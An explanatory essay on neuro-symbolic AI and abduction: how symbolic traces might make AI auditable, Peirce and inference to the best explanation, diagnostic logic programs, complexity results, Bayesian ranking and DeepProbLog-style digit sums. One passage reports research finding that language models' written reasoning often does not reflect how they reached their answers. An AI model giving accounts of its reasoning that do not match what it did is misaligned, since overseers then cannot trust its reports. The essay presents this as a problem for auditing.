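# Neuro-symbolic and abductive reasoning as routes to auditable AI, and their record in mathematics and medicine

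## What is neuro-symbolic reasoning, and what would it mean to audit it?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic programs, which work from facts and rules that people have written down. Both parts help produce the answer. A large neural network is hard to audit on its own, and much of the interest in neuro-symbolic systems comes from the hope that a person could audit the part of the reasoning that runs on readable rules.

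### Networks, symbols and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The trained network can then label photographs it was not trained on, but nobody can tell from reading the weights why it chose a label. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It produces answers, explanations or program code by repeating that prediction.

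A symbol is a discrete sign, such as the word "pedestrian" or the digit 7, that a program can store, compare and copy exactly. An if-then rule links symbols by stating that if some hold, another does too. A symbolic component reasons from a set of facts and rules called its knowledge base, which is laborious to fill. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, which concerns a 1970s program that advised on bacterial infections, uses the term "knowledge engineering" for mapping an expert's knowledge into a program.

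A toy knowledge base for a self-driving car might hold three rules:

- Rule 1: if the light is red, then the way is blocked.
- Rule 2: if a pedestrian is in the road, then the way is blocked.
- Rule 3: if the way is blocked, then the car must stop.

Suppose a camera and a neural network supply one fact, that a pedestrian is in the road. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies every rule it can. Rule 2 adds "the way is blocked", Rule 3 then adds "the car must stop", and the process ends because no rule has anything more to add. Backward chaining starts from the goal. To establish that the car must stop, Rule 3 requires that the way is blocked. Rule 1 would settle that if the light were red, but the knowledge base holds no such fact, so the program tries Rule 2 and finds the pedestrian. Either way the program can print a trace, the recorded sequence of steps that led to the output:

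pedestrian in the road → way blocked (Rule 2) → car must stop (Rule 3)

The facts and rules here entail the conclusion, which means that it must be true if they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logical Consequence* gives two standard ways to make this precise. In the first, a conclusion follows when it can be proved from the premises in small steps that the logic permits. In the second, it follows when there is no counterexample, meaning no interpretation of the symbols that makes the premises true and the conclusion untrue. For many logics, the two accounts provably agree. Neither requires the premises to be true. If the network mistakes a shadow on an empty road for a person, the argument is still valid and the car still stops.

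Each component is weak roughly where the other is strong. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes symbolic reasoning as sound but brittle when information is incomplete, and potentially intractable to compute in complex or open-ended settings. Neural networks cope with partial and noisy data but often lack explicit reasoning that people can inspect. For example, the three rules above don't cover a fallen tree. A network might well steer around one, but its engineers would struggle to explain why it did.

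### How much the name covers

Researchers disagree about which combinations deserve the label. A narrow and mathematical definition comes from De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*. It has two ingredients. A logic function *l* takes a sentence φ and an interpretation ω, which is one way of giving every symbol a value, and returns a non-zero number only where the sentence holds to the desired degree. A belief function *b*, which a neural network usually computes, gives the weight that the interpretation deserves. Inference multiplies the two and adds up the results over all interpretations:

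F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

The original has an integral in place of the sum, so that it covers continuous quantities too.

Their running example is the sentence that happiness is only possible with a coffee or a publication, with evidence from a camera in a mathematics department. If the network is certain that someone is happy and independently gives probability 0.5 to the coffee and to the publication, the three true-or-false symbols have eight interpretations. The four without happiness get weight zero and the other four get 0.25 each. One of those four, happiness with neither coffee nor publication, violates the sentence, so the interpretations that satisfy it have a total weight of 0.75. In a common fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees, the two values of 0.5 add up to one, and the sentence counts as fully true. An auditor who has the network's outputs and the rule therefore also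 needs to know which logic combines them.

De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that fit the definition, including DeepProbLog, which attaches a network's probabilities to the facts of a logic program, and Logic Tensor Networks, which work with fuzzy truth values. The definition is loose enough to also admit Neural Logic Machines, in which neural networks compute the meaning of the rules themselves. De Smet and De Raedt concede that this opens a debate about what is really symbolic. It is not obvious where a language model that writes a program and then runs it would fit in the formula.

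*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which the symbolic component can be any computer program, including one that a language model calls as a tool. This definition covers AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program whose network picks moves within the explicit rules of Go, and AlphaProof, whose network proposes proof steps in Lean, a language in which a machine checks every step. It also covers language models that query databases or run code, and networks designed to satisfy the equations of physics. Ordinary commercial products that wrap a neural model in hand-written code count as implicitly neuro-symbolic. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, whose stricter definition De Smet and De Raedt adopt, are among the RAIL paper's seventeen authors, so the two definitions do not come from rival camps.

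Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use an intermediate definition that is probably the most useful for auditing. They count a tool call, a document lookup or a written chain of reasoning only if it yields a typed artifact, such as a query, a program or a proof, that an explicit procedure then runs or checks. A language model that only pulls search results into its prompt doesn't qualify, but one that writes a database query for a query engine to validate and execute does, and the query gives an auditor something definite to examine. Without a criterion like this, the label "neuro-symbolic" means little. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), who reviewed 172 papers on language and vision in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that authors often apply it to methods with no structured symbolic framework.

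### Four questions for an audit

An audit in corporate governance is often a review of procedures. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) object that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 establish whether an organisation has a risk-management process, but not whether any particular decision is correct. They treat auditing as a technical capacity with three parts: proving that a system follows a stated rule (verification), logging the chain of reasoning behind a decision (traceability), and fixing an error without retraining the whole network (correction).

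That division suits someone choosing an architecture. It suits someone judging a particular answer less well, because a proof of adherence to a stated rule takes the rule as given and leaves open whether the symbols match the world. Four separate questions do that job better:

1. Are the symbols read correctly from the input?
2. Are the rules right?
3. Does the conclusion follow from the symbols and the rules?
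4. Is the trace faithful, in the sense that it shows the computation which produced the answer?

A system can pass three of these and fail the remaining one. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier work by Marconato and colleagues that fits the car above. Suppose the network is trained only on whether the car should have stopped. Red lights and pedestrians both require stopping, so the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "the light is red", Rules 1 and 3 fire, and the car stops. The rules are right, the conclusion follows from them, and the trace records exactly the steps that ran, but the symbol is wrong. A test of the car's decisions would not expose the fault, because the car behaved properly.

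The fault appears when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people. The engineers therefore delete Rule 1. When a pedestrian steps out, the network again outputs "the light is red", no rule fires, and the ambulance drives on. Researchers call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut.

Good results on a test set therefore show less about the symbols than one might expect. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) gives a similar example of a robot that picks up the red mug when told to, but may depend on some incidental cue or fail on new combinations of familiar words. It proposes reporting a profile of results against a declared standard, since a system may pass an audit of reference to objects but fail an audit of inference.

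When a language model supplies the symbols, it can add premises that the source text doesn't support. *CPUNeSy* (2026) distinguishes two ways of reaching the same wrong answer. In one, the model's own reasoning skips or invents a step. In the other, the model writes down an unsupported premise, and a solver (a program that finds solutions to a problem in formal logic or shows that none exist) processes it correctly. Pairing a language model with a solver largely prevents the first error but not, by itself, the second, because most such pipelines test a premise only by checking whether the solver can still run.

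A solver cannot establish on its own whether the rules are right. A formal guarantee holds only relative to the written specification, and as Marra and colleagues note, a system may provably satisfy its specification and still fail to do what its users intended. If the toy car had no rule about fallen trees, it could perceive the scene correctly, reason without error, log every step and still hit a fallen tree.

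The two components differ sharply in how faithful their records are to the computation that ran. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls a symbolic process trace faithful by construction, since the steps in the log are the steps that ran. A language model's written rationale is reconstructed afterward and may not match the computation inside the network. An auditor of a mixed system finds both kinds of record in one file, and the paper recommends marking which parts of an explanation are guaranteed by the system's structure and which are a best effort. Even the guaranteed part is incomplete. In the pedestrian case, the trace begins at "the light is red" and doesn't explain how the network reached that conclusion.

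*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test. If an answer depends on a recorded step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. The toy car passes, because it no longer stops for a correctly labelled pedestrian once Rule 2 is deleted. Language models pass less consistently. The paper cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which models often gave the same answer after experimenters cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it. It also cites a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many such tests demand too much, because a trace can influence the answer without spelling out every cue. The paper concludes that researchers should measure faithfulness case by case and not assume it. It also distinguishes faithfulness from validity, since a trace can accurately report reasoning that is wrong.

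### Why mathematics and medicine

Mathematics and medicine are useful test domains because the four questions have such different answers in each. Nwadike and colleagues count mathematics among the closed worlds governed by explicit rules. A proof consists of small steps that a logic either permits or forbids, so a machine can check every one. The rules are few, public and old. Reading the symbols is also a smaller problem, because the input to a proof checker is already symbolic. However, a person or a model must first translate the informal statement, and if the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof will prove a different theorem from the one intended.

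Complete checking also makes it less important how a proof was found. Chiatti and colleagues observe that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result used to prove a theorem. But its output can be fully verified, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Physicians rarely have certain facts or rules without exceptions. Patients misremember, measurements carry error, and two readers may disagree about the same scan. Infection usually causes fever, but in some elderly patients it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, from inductive ones, in which they only make it likely. Its example of an inductive argument is expecting a swan to be white because every swan so far has been. Much clinical inference is also only likely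 to be right, and diagnosis in particular relies on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A new blood test may therefore overturn a diagnosis, whereas adding premises to a valid deductive argument never invalidates its conclusion.

The rules also can't always be checked against an agreed text. PUFF, a 1970s program that interpreted lung-function tests, kept all its diagnostic knowledge in 55 if-then rules. Engineers got these rules from one expert physiologist over a long collaboration, and no medical textbook of the time contained them. Anyone could read the rules and confirm that PUFF had applied them correctly, but checking whether the rules themselves were right required consulting other physicians and seeing how the patients' illnesses developed.

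## What does abduction add to deduction and induction?

Deduction derives what a set of premises already implies, and induction extends an observed pattern to new cases. Abduction adds a hypothesis, usually about a cause, because the hypothesis would explain an observation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, and philosophers and computer scientists have since defined it in somewhat different ways.

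### Peirce's three forms of inference

In an 1878 essay, Peirce illustrated three forms of inference with a bag of white beans. Each form uses two of the same three statements as premises and the third as its conclusion.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in this bag is white. These beans came from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag. These beans are white. | Every bean in this bag is white. |
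| Abduction (Peirce then called it "hypothesis") | Every bean in this bag is white. These beans are white. | These beans came from this bag. |

The deduction cannot fail if its premises are true. The induction fails if the handful happened to miss a black bean, and the abduction fails if the beans came from some other bag. Logicians call the pattern "if A then C; C; therefore A" affirming the consequent, and it is a fallacy if someone offers it as a deduction. Peirce's later schema for abduction claims less:

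- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Philosophers now draw the line between induction and abduction somewhat differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025), an inductive inference rests on statistics alone. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, one can expect a particular Flemish student to speak both. An abductive inference relies on explanation, with or without statistics. In the entry's example, Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, but have now been out jogging together. Most people would conclude that they have made up, even without statistics on such cases. An auditor could check the inference about the student against a survey, but would have to check the one about Tim and Harry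 by asking what else might explain the jogging.

### Generating hypotheses and selecting them

Peirce wrote inconsistently about abduction for more than fifty years. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, points out that he described it both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. Most scholars take forming hypotheses to be the main meaning. On this reading, abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction derives predictions from it, and induction judges it by how many of the predictions come true.

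Peirce's own schema fits that reading badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the inference begins. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead select hypotheses worth testing, but rejected this because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact. The encyclopedia entry suggests in reply that perhaps only a handful of them would explain the fact satisfactorily.

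Peirce's schema can fail to decide between even two contradictory theories, because it can give a reason to suspect that each is true. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning combines a substance with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it.

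Gilbert Harman addressed this problem in 1965 with an account he called inference to the best explanation. One infers that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis. Harman suggested that a better explanation might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more, but he declined to say how to weigh these qualities. His account is mostly about choosing among hypotheses. In Peter Lipton's later account, a reasoner first generates a limited set of plausible candidates and then accepts the best of them.

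Salimi and colleagues build their definition on Lipton's because the old dispute has carried over into AI. Some researchers test abduction by asking a system to pick an explanation from a list and others by asking it to write one, so results reported as abduction may measure different abilities. Programs can also carry out some stages more fully than others. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that no rules could govern the invention of hypotheses, since the right guess is often unlike anything that came before. Classical abductive programs avoid this difficulty by searching through combinations of hypotheses that their designers listed in advance. Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of inference that introduces a new idea, and in that sense these programs perform only part of abduction.

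### A definition in logic

Computer scientists needed a definition precise enough to program. Let T be a theory, meaning the rules and background facts in a knowledge base, and let O be the observations. An explanation is a set H of hypotheses, chosen from a permitted list, that meets three conditions:

1. T and H together entail O.
2. H is consistent with T.
3. H is minimal, so that no smaller part of H would do.

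Each part of the definition excludes a worthless answer. Without a list of permitted hypotheses, every observation would count as its own explanation, because "the patient has a fever" entails that the patient has a fever. Without the consistency requirement, any hypothesis that contradicted the theory would explain everything, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. The minimality requirement excludes irrelevant additions. Dellsén explains that such additions are a serious problem for the hypothetico-deductive model of science, which counts a theory as confirmed when its predictions come true. If a theory predicts the data, so does the same theory with an arbitrary claim attached, and the model counts both as confirmed.

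These conditions still don't capture everything people mean by an explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, the length of the shadow also entails the height of the pole, but doesn't explain it. The logical definition gives sensible results only if the rules go from cause to effect and the permitted list contains only causes.

Requiring a theory to entail the evidence is also too strict when the theory only gives probabilities. Dellsén imagines a new geological theory that puts the chance of an earthquake in a certain city next week at 10%, while every rival puts it below 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, the new theory deserves some credit, even though it didn't entail the earthquake. Medical rules are mostly probabilistic too, because few diseases produce all their symptoms in every patient.

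### Abductive logic programs

An abductive logic program is a direct implementation of the definition. It has three parts: a set of if-then rules, a list of permitted hypotheses, which programmers call abducibles, and a set of integrity constraints, which forbid certain combinations. A small program for three diseases might look like this:

- Rules for fever: fever if flu; fever if pneumonia.
- Rules for cough: cough if flu; cough if pneumonia.
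- Rules for chest pain: chest pain if pneumonia; chest pain if rib fracture.
- Permitted hypotheses: flu, pneumonia, rib fracture.
- Integrity constraint: pneumonia and a clear chest scan cannot occur together.

Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and chest pain. The program works backward from each finding, much like ordinary backward chaining. The difference is that when it reaches a permitted hypothesis that it cannot prove, it assumes the hypothesis and carries on. One run produces this trace:

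fever ← flu (assumed)
cough ← flu (already assumed)
chest pain ← rib fracture (assumed)

The result is the explanation {flu, rib fracture}. The program then tries the other rule for fever, which leads it to assume pneumonia. Pneumonia also accounts for the cough and the chest pain, so {pneumonia} is an explanation by itself. A third attempt, with flu for the fever and pneumonia for the chest pain, gives {flu, pneumonia}. The program discards that set because it is not minimal, since pneumonia alone is enough. The constraint has no effect yet because nobody has scanned the patient's chest.

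### Diagnosis as set covering

Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983), in *A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They generalised the set-covering problem, a mathematical problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. In their model, each disease corresponds to the set of findings it causes, and a diagnosis is a group of diseases whose sets together cover everything observed. The model can therefore handle patients with several disorders at once.

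Peng and Reggia's *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* defines the simplest version as having four components, ⟨D, M, C, M⁺⟩. D is the set of disorders, M is the set of possible manifestations (symptoms), C records which disorders cause which manifestations, and M⁺ is the set of manifestations this patient has. In the running example, M⁺ is all of M.

A program can build the covers by taking one finding at a time. Fever has two possible causes, which gives {flu} and {pneumonia}. The cough changes nothing, because both diseases cause it. Pneumonia also covers the chest pain, but flu does not, so the program extends {flu} with each cause of chest pain to get {flu, pneumonia} and {flu, rib fracture}. It drops {flu, pneumonia} because it contains the smaller cover {pneumonia}. This leaves the same two minimal explanations as before, {pneumonia} and {flu, rib fracture}. Starting with the chest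 pain would give the same result.

The two methods can give different results when a finding is absent. If a patient has chest pain but no fever or cough, {pneumonia} still covers everything observed. In the logic program, however, pneumonia entails fever. If the program also records that the patient has no fever, and a constraint prevents a fever from being both present and absent, the program rules out pneumonia as inconsistent with the facts. This is too strict, because some patients have pneumonia without a fever.

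So far, neither method determines which of the two explanations is better. A common rule of thumb is to prefer the fewest diseases, which favours pneumonia. Probabilities give a better reason to favour it. Suppose that 5% of comparable patients have flu, 1% have pneumonia and 0.2% have a rib fracture, that the three occur independently, and that each disease always causes its listed findings, which have no other cause. The probability of pneumonia alone is then 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.998, because the patient must have pneumonia and neither of the other conditions. The probability of flu and a fracture without pneumonia is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.99. Pneumonia alone is about 96 times as probable.

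Five combinations of diseases would produce all three findings:

| Diseases present | Probability before the findings | Probability after the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia only | 0.009481 | 93.9% |
| Pneumonia and flu | 0.000499 | 4.9% |
| Flu and rib fracture | 0.000099 | 1.0% |
| Pneumonia and rib fracture | 0.000019 | 0.2% |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

Pneumonia with flu is about five times as probable as flu with a fracture, even though it is not a minimal explanation. Flu is so common that some pneumonia patients will have it by coincidence. A program that reports only minimal explanations would leave out the second most probable state of the patient, which matters if flu needs its own treatment.

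Choosing the explanation with the fewest diseases can also give the wrong answer. If fewer than about one patient in 9,500 had pneumonia, flu with a fracture would be more probable than pneumonia alone, even though it involves two diseases instead of one. Peng and Reggia therefore identify when each criterion for choosing a hypothesis is appropriate and when it is not. In experiments published by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in 2007 and cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones.

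### Withdrawing the diagnosis

Now suppose a chest scan comes back clear. The integrity constraint excludes every combination that includes pneumonia, which removes four of the five rows in the table. Only flu with a rib fracture is left, and its probability rises from 1% to 100%. The program withdraws its diagnosis of pneumonia. It made no mistake in reaching that diagnosis, since pneumonia was the best explanation of the three findings it had before the scan. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new premise can overturn its conclusion.

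The reversal here depends entirely on the constraint, which is a strong claim about scans. Suppose instead that a scan looks clear in 10% of patients with pneumonia and in everyone without it. The combined weight of the four pneumonia rows then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which is still about ten times the 0.000099 for flu with a fracture. Pneumonia remains the diagnosis, with a probability of 91%. The scan would have to miss fewer than 1% of pneumonias before flu with a fracture became more probable. Someone auditing the program would therefore need to ask where the constraint came from.

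### The cost of the search

Three diseases allow only eight combinations, but each additional disease doubles the number. *Abduction by classification and assembly* describes Red-2, a program that used 54 elementary hypotheses to identify antibodies in blood. Those hypotheses allow 2⁵⁴ combinations, or about 18 quadrillion. A computer testing a billion combinations per second would need about seven months to test them all.

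A cleverer method can avoid trying every combination in some cases, but probably not in all. Bylander and colleagues, in *The computational complexity of abduction* (1994), studied the problem of finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data. They proved that it is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Three features make abduction hard in their analysis:

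- Some hypotheses are incompatible with one another.
- Some hypotheses cancel the effects of others, as when a drug suppresses the fever that an infection would cause.
- The program has to find the most plausible combination and not just any combination that works.

They also identified a restricted class of problems that a program can solve efficiently.

The difficulty increases when the theory can contain any formula made from true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". *Compilability of Abduction* points out that verifying a proposed explanation then takes two checks, one for consistency and one for entailment. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1995 that deciding whether any explanation exists in this general case is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers believe to be harder than NP. Roughly speaking, even a program that guessed the right hypothesis would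 have to show that the observation follows in every situation the theory allows.

Few restrictions on the rules make the problem easy. Nordh and Zanuttini (2005), in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, classified the problem by the kind of rule it allows. Unless P equals NP, efficient methods exist in their setting only for very weak rules, each of which fixes the truth value of one statement or requires two statements to have the same or opposite truth values. An ordinary rule such as "fever if flu" falls outside that class, although some problems made of such rules, including the three-disease example, are still easy. Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, concluded that one established method, which lists all the explanations, probably cannot be improved.

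In *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction*, Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) measure how fast the running time grows with the number of variables, n, in the knowledge base. Exhaustive search needs about 2ⁿ steps. They reduce this to about 2^(n/2) when every rule requires exactly one statement in a list to be true. For 40 variables, that means about a million steps instead of a trillion. They also show that for some common types of rule no algorithm can do substantially better than 2ⁿ, assuming a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability.

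These results all concern the worst case, and modern solvers can handle many practical problems. Designers can also choose or simplify a domain so that the worst case doesn't arise. In Red-2, modest assumptions about the domain were enough to make assembling hypotheses efficient. Other common shortcuts are to stop at the first explanation found or to limit the number of diseases in a hypothesis. A program that does either may return a valid explanation that isn't the best one, so its log should mention the shortcut.

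### The best of a bad lot

Even an exhaustive search covers only the hypotheses on the list. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that this undermines inference to the best explanation in general. The chosen explanation may be merely "the best of a bad lot", because people have no special gift for thinking of the right candidates. The inference is reliable only if the true explanation is usually among those considered.

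Astronomy has examples of both success and failure in abduction. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet close to the Sun, but no such planet exists. The correct explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody could have listed as a candidate at the time.

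The three-disease program has the same weakness. A blood clot in the lung, or pulmonary embolism, can cause chest pain, a cough and a fever, but the knowledge base does not include it. Suppose an embolism affects one in a thousand comparable patients and, for simplicity, always causes all three findings and leaves the scan clear. After the scan, an embolism alone would be more than nine times as probable as flu with a rib fracture. The program gives flu with a rib fracture a probability of 100%, because its knowledge base contains no other explanation that fits the findings.

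One reply, which Lipton discussed, is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true, which makes the list complete by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a hypothesis is hardly informative and generally makes no clear predictions, so it would rank very low as an explanation. Under the logical definition, it would not count as an explanation, because "some other disease" does not entail a cough.

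Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed a different repair, accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Philosophers have no agreed standard for "good enough", but a program can use a crude one based on how probable the findings are. Before the scan, the model predicted that about 1% of patients would have all three findings, and that only about one patient in 10,000 would have them without pneumonia. A result that is improbable under every hypothesis on the list is some evidence that the list is incomplete, but rare combinations occur, and a program that flags such results too readily would produce many false alarms.

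Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion instead. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we can infer that it is closer to the truth than they are, but not that it is true. This avoids the objection, and it may be enough for a scientist deciding which theory to develop, but it is less useful to a physician deciding whether to treat a patient for an embolism.

Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection only works against badly formulated versions of the inference. In Davey's example, someone finds a mess in the kitchen and, angry with one roommate, never considers that the other might have made it. The inference fails because this person was careless in listing the possible explanations. Davey therefore requires the hypothesis to be the best of all those "easily available", including any that a moment's calm thought, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend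 would supply.

Davey's standard is sensible for reasoners who can look further. The toy program cannot, so the duty of care falls on the people who built its knowledge base and the clinician who uses it. Leaving out pulmonary embolism would be negligent by this standard, because any medical textbook lists it as a cause of chest pain. However, the standard concerns justified belief, so a careful physician who has ruled out every alternative in the textbooks may be justified in a diagnosis that later turns out to be false.

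### Abduction and Bayesian inference

The probabilities in the disease example come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the evidence E is known:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the example, the likelihood was 1 for the five combinations that cover the findings and 0 for the rest, so the priors alone determined how the five ranked. Bayes' rule also works when a disease causes a finding only some of the time. If pneumonia caused chest pain in only 30% of cases, it would be about 29 times as probable as flu with a fracture, instead of 96 times.

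Bayes' rule has no term for explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether explanation should play a part. Van Fraassen argued that a rule for abduction is redundant if it gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule. If it gives different ones, for instance by adding a bonus for good explanations, he argued that a person who follows it can be led to accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

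The philosophers Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. Igor Douven and others have since found that some rules with an explanatory bonus assign a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule does. Whether that is worth the risk of incoherent betting depends on the task. A hospital that needs an early warning might accept that risk, but it would lose the guarantee that the program's probabilities are consistent with one another.

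Other philosophers see no conflict between abduction and Bayesian reasoning. Lipton suggested that people use explanatory judgments to set their priors and likelihoods when they have nothing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this advice is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much higher the prior of a better explanation should be. Stathis Psillos proposed using abduction to pick the hypotheses worth testing and then Bayes' rule to govern the tests. Dellsén favours a hybrid account in which comparing explanations lets people with limited time and memory approximate the correct probabilities.

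Psillos's division of labour suits diagnosis well. An abductive search finds the combinations of diseases that would account for the findings, and Bayes' rule ranks them. When reliable figures exist for how common each disease is, simplicity adds little to the ranking. Without them, simplicity is a rough substitute that can mislead, as the case of pneumonia with flu showed. But Bayes' rule doesn't protect against a bad lot, because the probabilities of the listed combinations still add up to one, whatever the list leaves out.

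### What a trace of an abductive inference can guarantee

Suppose the program logs its second diagnosis, flu with a rib fracture, along with the rules and assumptions behind it. An auditor can verify the logical part of this without trusting the program:

- **Entailment:** flu gives the fever and the cough, and the fracture gives the chest pain.
- **Consistency:** neither assumption violates the constraint about the scan.
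- **Minimality:** without flu nothing explains the fever, and without the fracture nothing explains the chest pain.

To test minimality, it is enough to remove one hypothesis at a time. If any smaller subset entailed the findings, so would a set with only one hypothesis removed, because adding hypotheses does not undo an entailment. For simple if-then rules like these, all three checks are fast even when the original search was slow.

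Confirming that an explanation is the best one takes more work. The auditor has to know how the program ranked its candidates, and either repeat the search or have proof that it missed nothing. The log therefore needs to include the permitted hypotheses, the priors and any limit on the search. It also needs the date and the findings known at the time. Without them, an auditor who knew about the clear scan could not tell whether the earlier diagnosis of pneumonia was an error or a reasonable conclusion from less evidence.

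Every line in a deductive trace is either a premise or a consequence of the premises. The abductive trace also contains assumptions, "flu" and "rib fracture", which are neither. The program introduced them because they would account for the findings. Checking the log cannot show that the patient has a broken rib. Confirming the fracture takes another observation, such as an X-ray.

A reader also cannot tell from the log whether the program considered enough hypotheses. If the patient has a pulmonary embolism but the program considered only flu and a fracture, the entries for both will still pass every logical check. The program could print the one-in-10,000 figure next to its diagnosis, which would give the clinician a reason to consider diseases not on the list.

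## How are neural networks and logical rules combined in one model?

In a common design, a neural network takes raw input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each of several concepts, which are human-named symbols such as "this image shows a 2". Logical rules then turn the concepts into an answer. These systems differ in the arithmetic that joins the network and the rules, and in whether they still use the rules after training.

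Researchers often compare them on a digit-sum task that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018). The system receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training data include the correct sum for each pair of images, but not the digit that each image shows. Suppose that the correct sum for one pair is 3 and that the network outputs these probabilities, with zero for every other digit:

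| | Shows a 1 | Shows a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.7 |

### Exact probabilities: DeepProbLog

In DeepProbLog, which builds on the probabilistic logic language ProbLog, the digit-sum program has two lines. One makes the network the source of probabilities for facts of the form "image X shows digit A". The other is a rule that the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows A, Y shows B, and A + B = Z.

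If the two images are independent, the probability of each combination of digits is a product:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum is 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | No |

An image cannot show both a 1 and a 2, so at most one of the two combinations that sum to 3 can be correct. The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

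This calculation is a weighted model count. In logic, a model of a sentence is an interpretation that makes it true. Weighted model counting gives every interpretation a weight, here the product of the probabilities of its parts, and adds up the weights of the models. De Smet and De Raedt show that weighted model counting is a special case of their formula F(φ), where the logic function is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 otherwise.

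Training adjusts the network's weights to bring 0.62 closer to 1. Moving a little probability from 2 to 1 for the first image raises the result by 0.4 times that amount, because 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Moving it from 1 to 2 for the second image raises the result by 0.6 times the amount. The network therefore assigns more probability to "1 and 2", even though nobody has labelled either digit. A single sum of 3 is also compatible with "2 and 1", so the network needs examples with other sums to learn which shape is which digit. In some tasks, the examples never determine this, which leads to reasoning shortcuts.

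According to the extended paper by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, keeping addition in a separate rule lets a network that has learned single digits this way also add longer numbers without more training.

### Keeping only the best proofs: Scallop

Li, Huang and Naik (2023) describe Scallop, a language that by default gives up exact probabilities for speed. It builds on Datalog, a logic language related to database queries. Scallop attaches a tag to every fact, and the programmer chooses how the tags combine as the rules run.

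One option keeps only the *k* most probable proofs of an answer. With k = 1, the default, Scallop would keep "1 and 2" in the example and return 0.56. With k = 2 it would also keep "2 and 1" and return the exact 0.62. Another option takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or", which gives 0.7.

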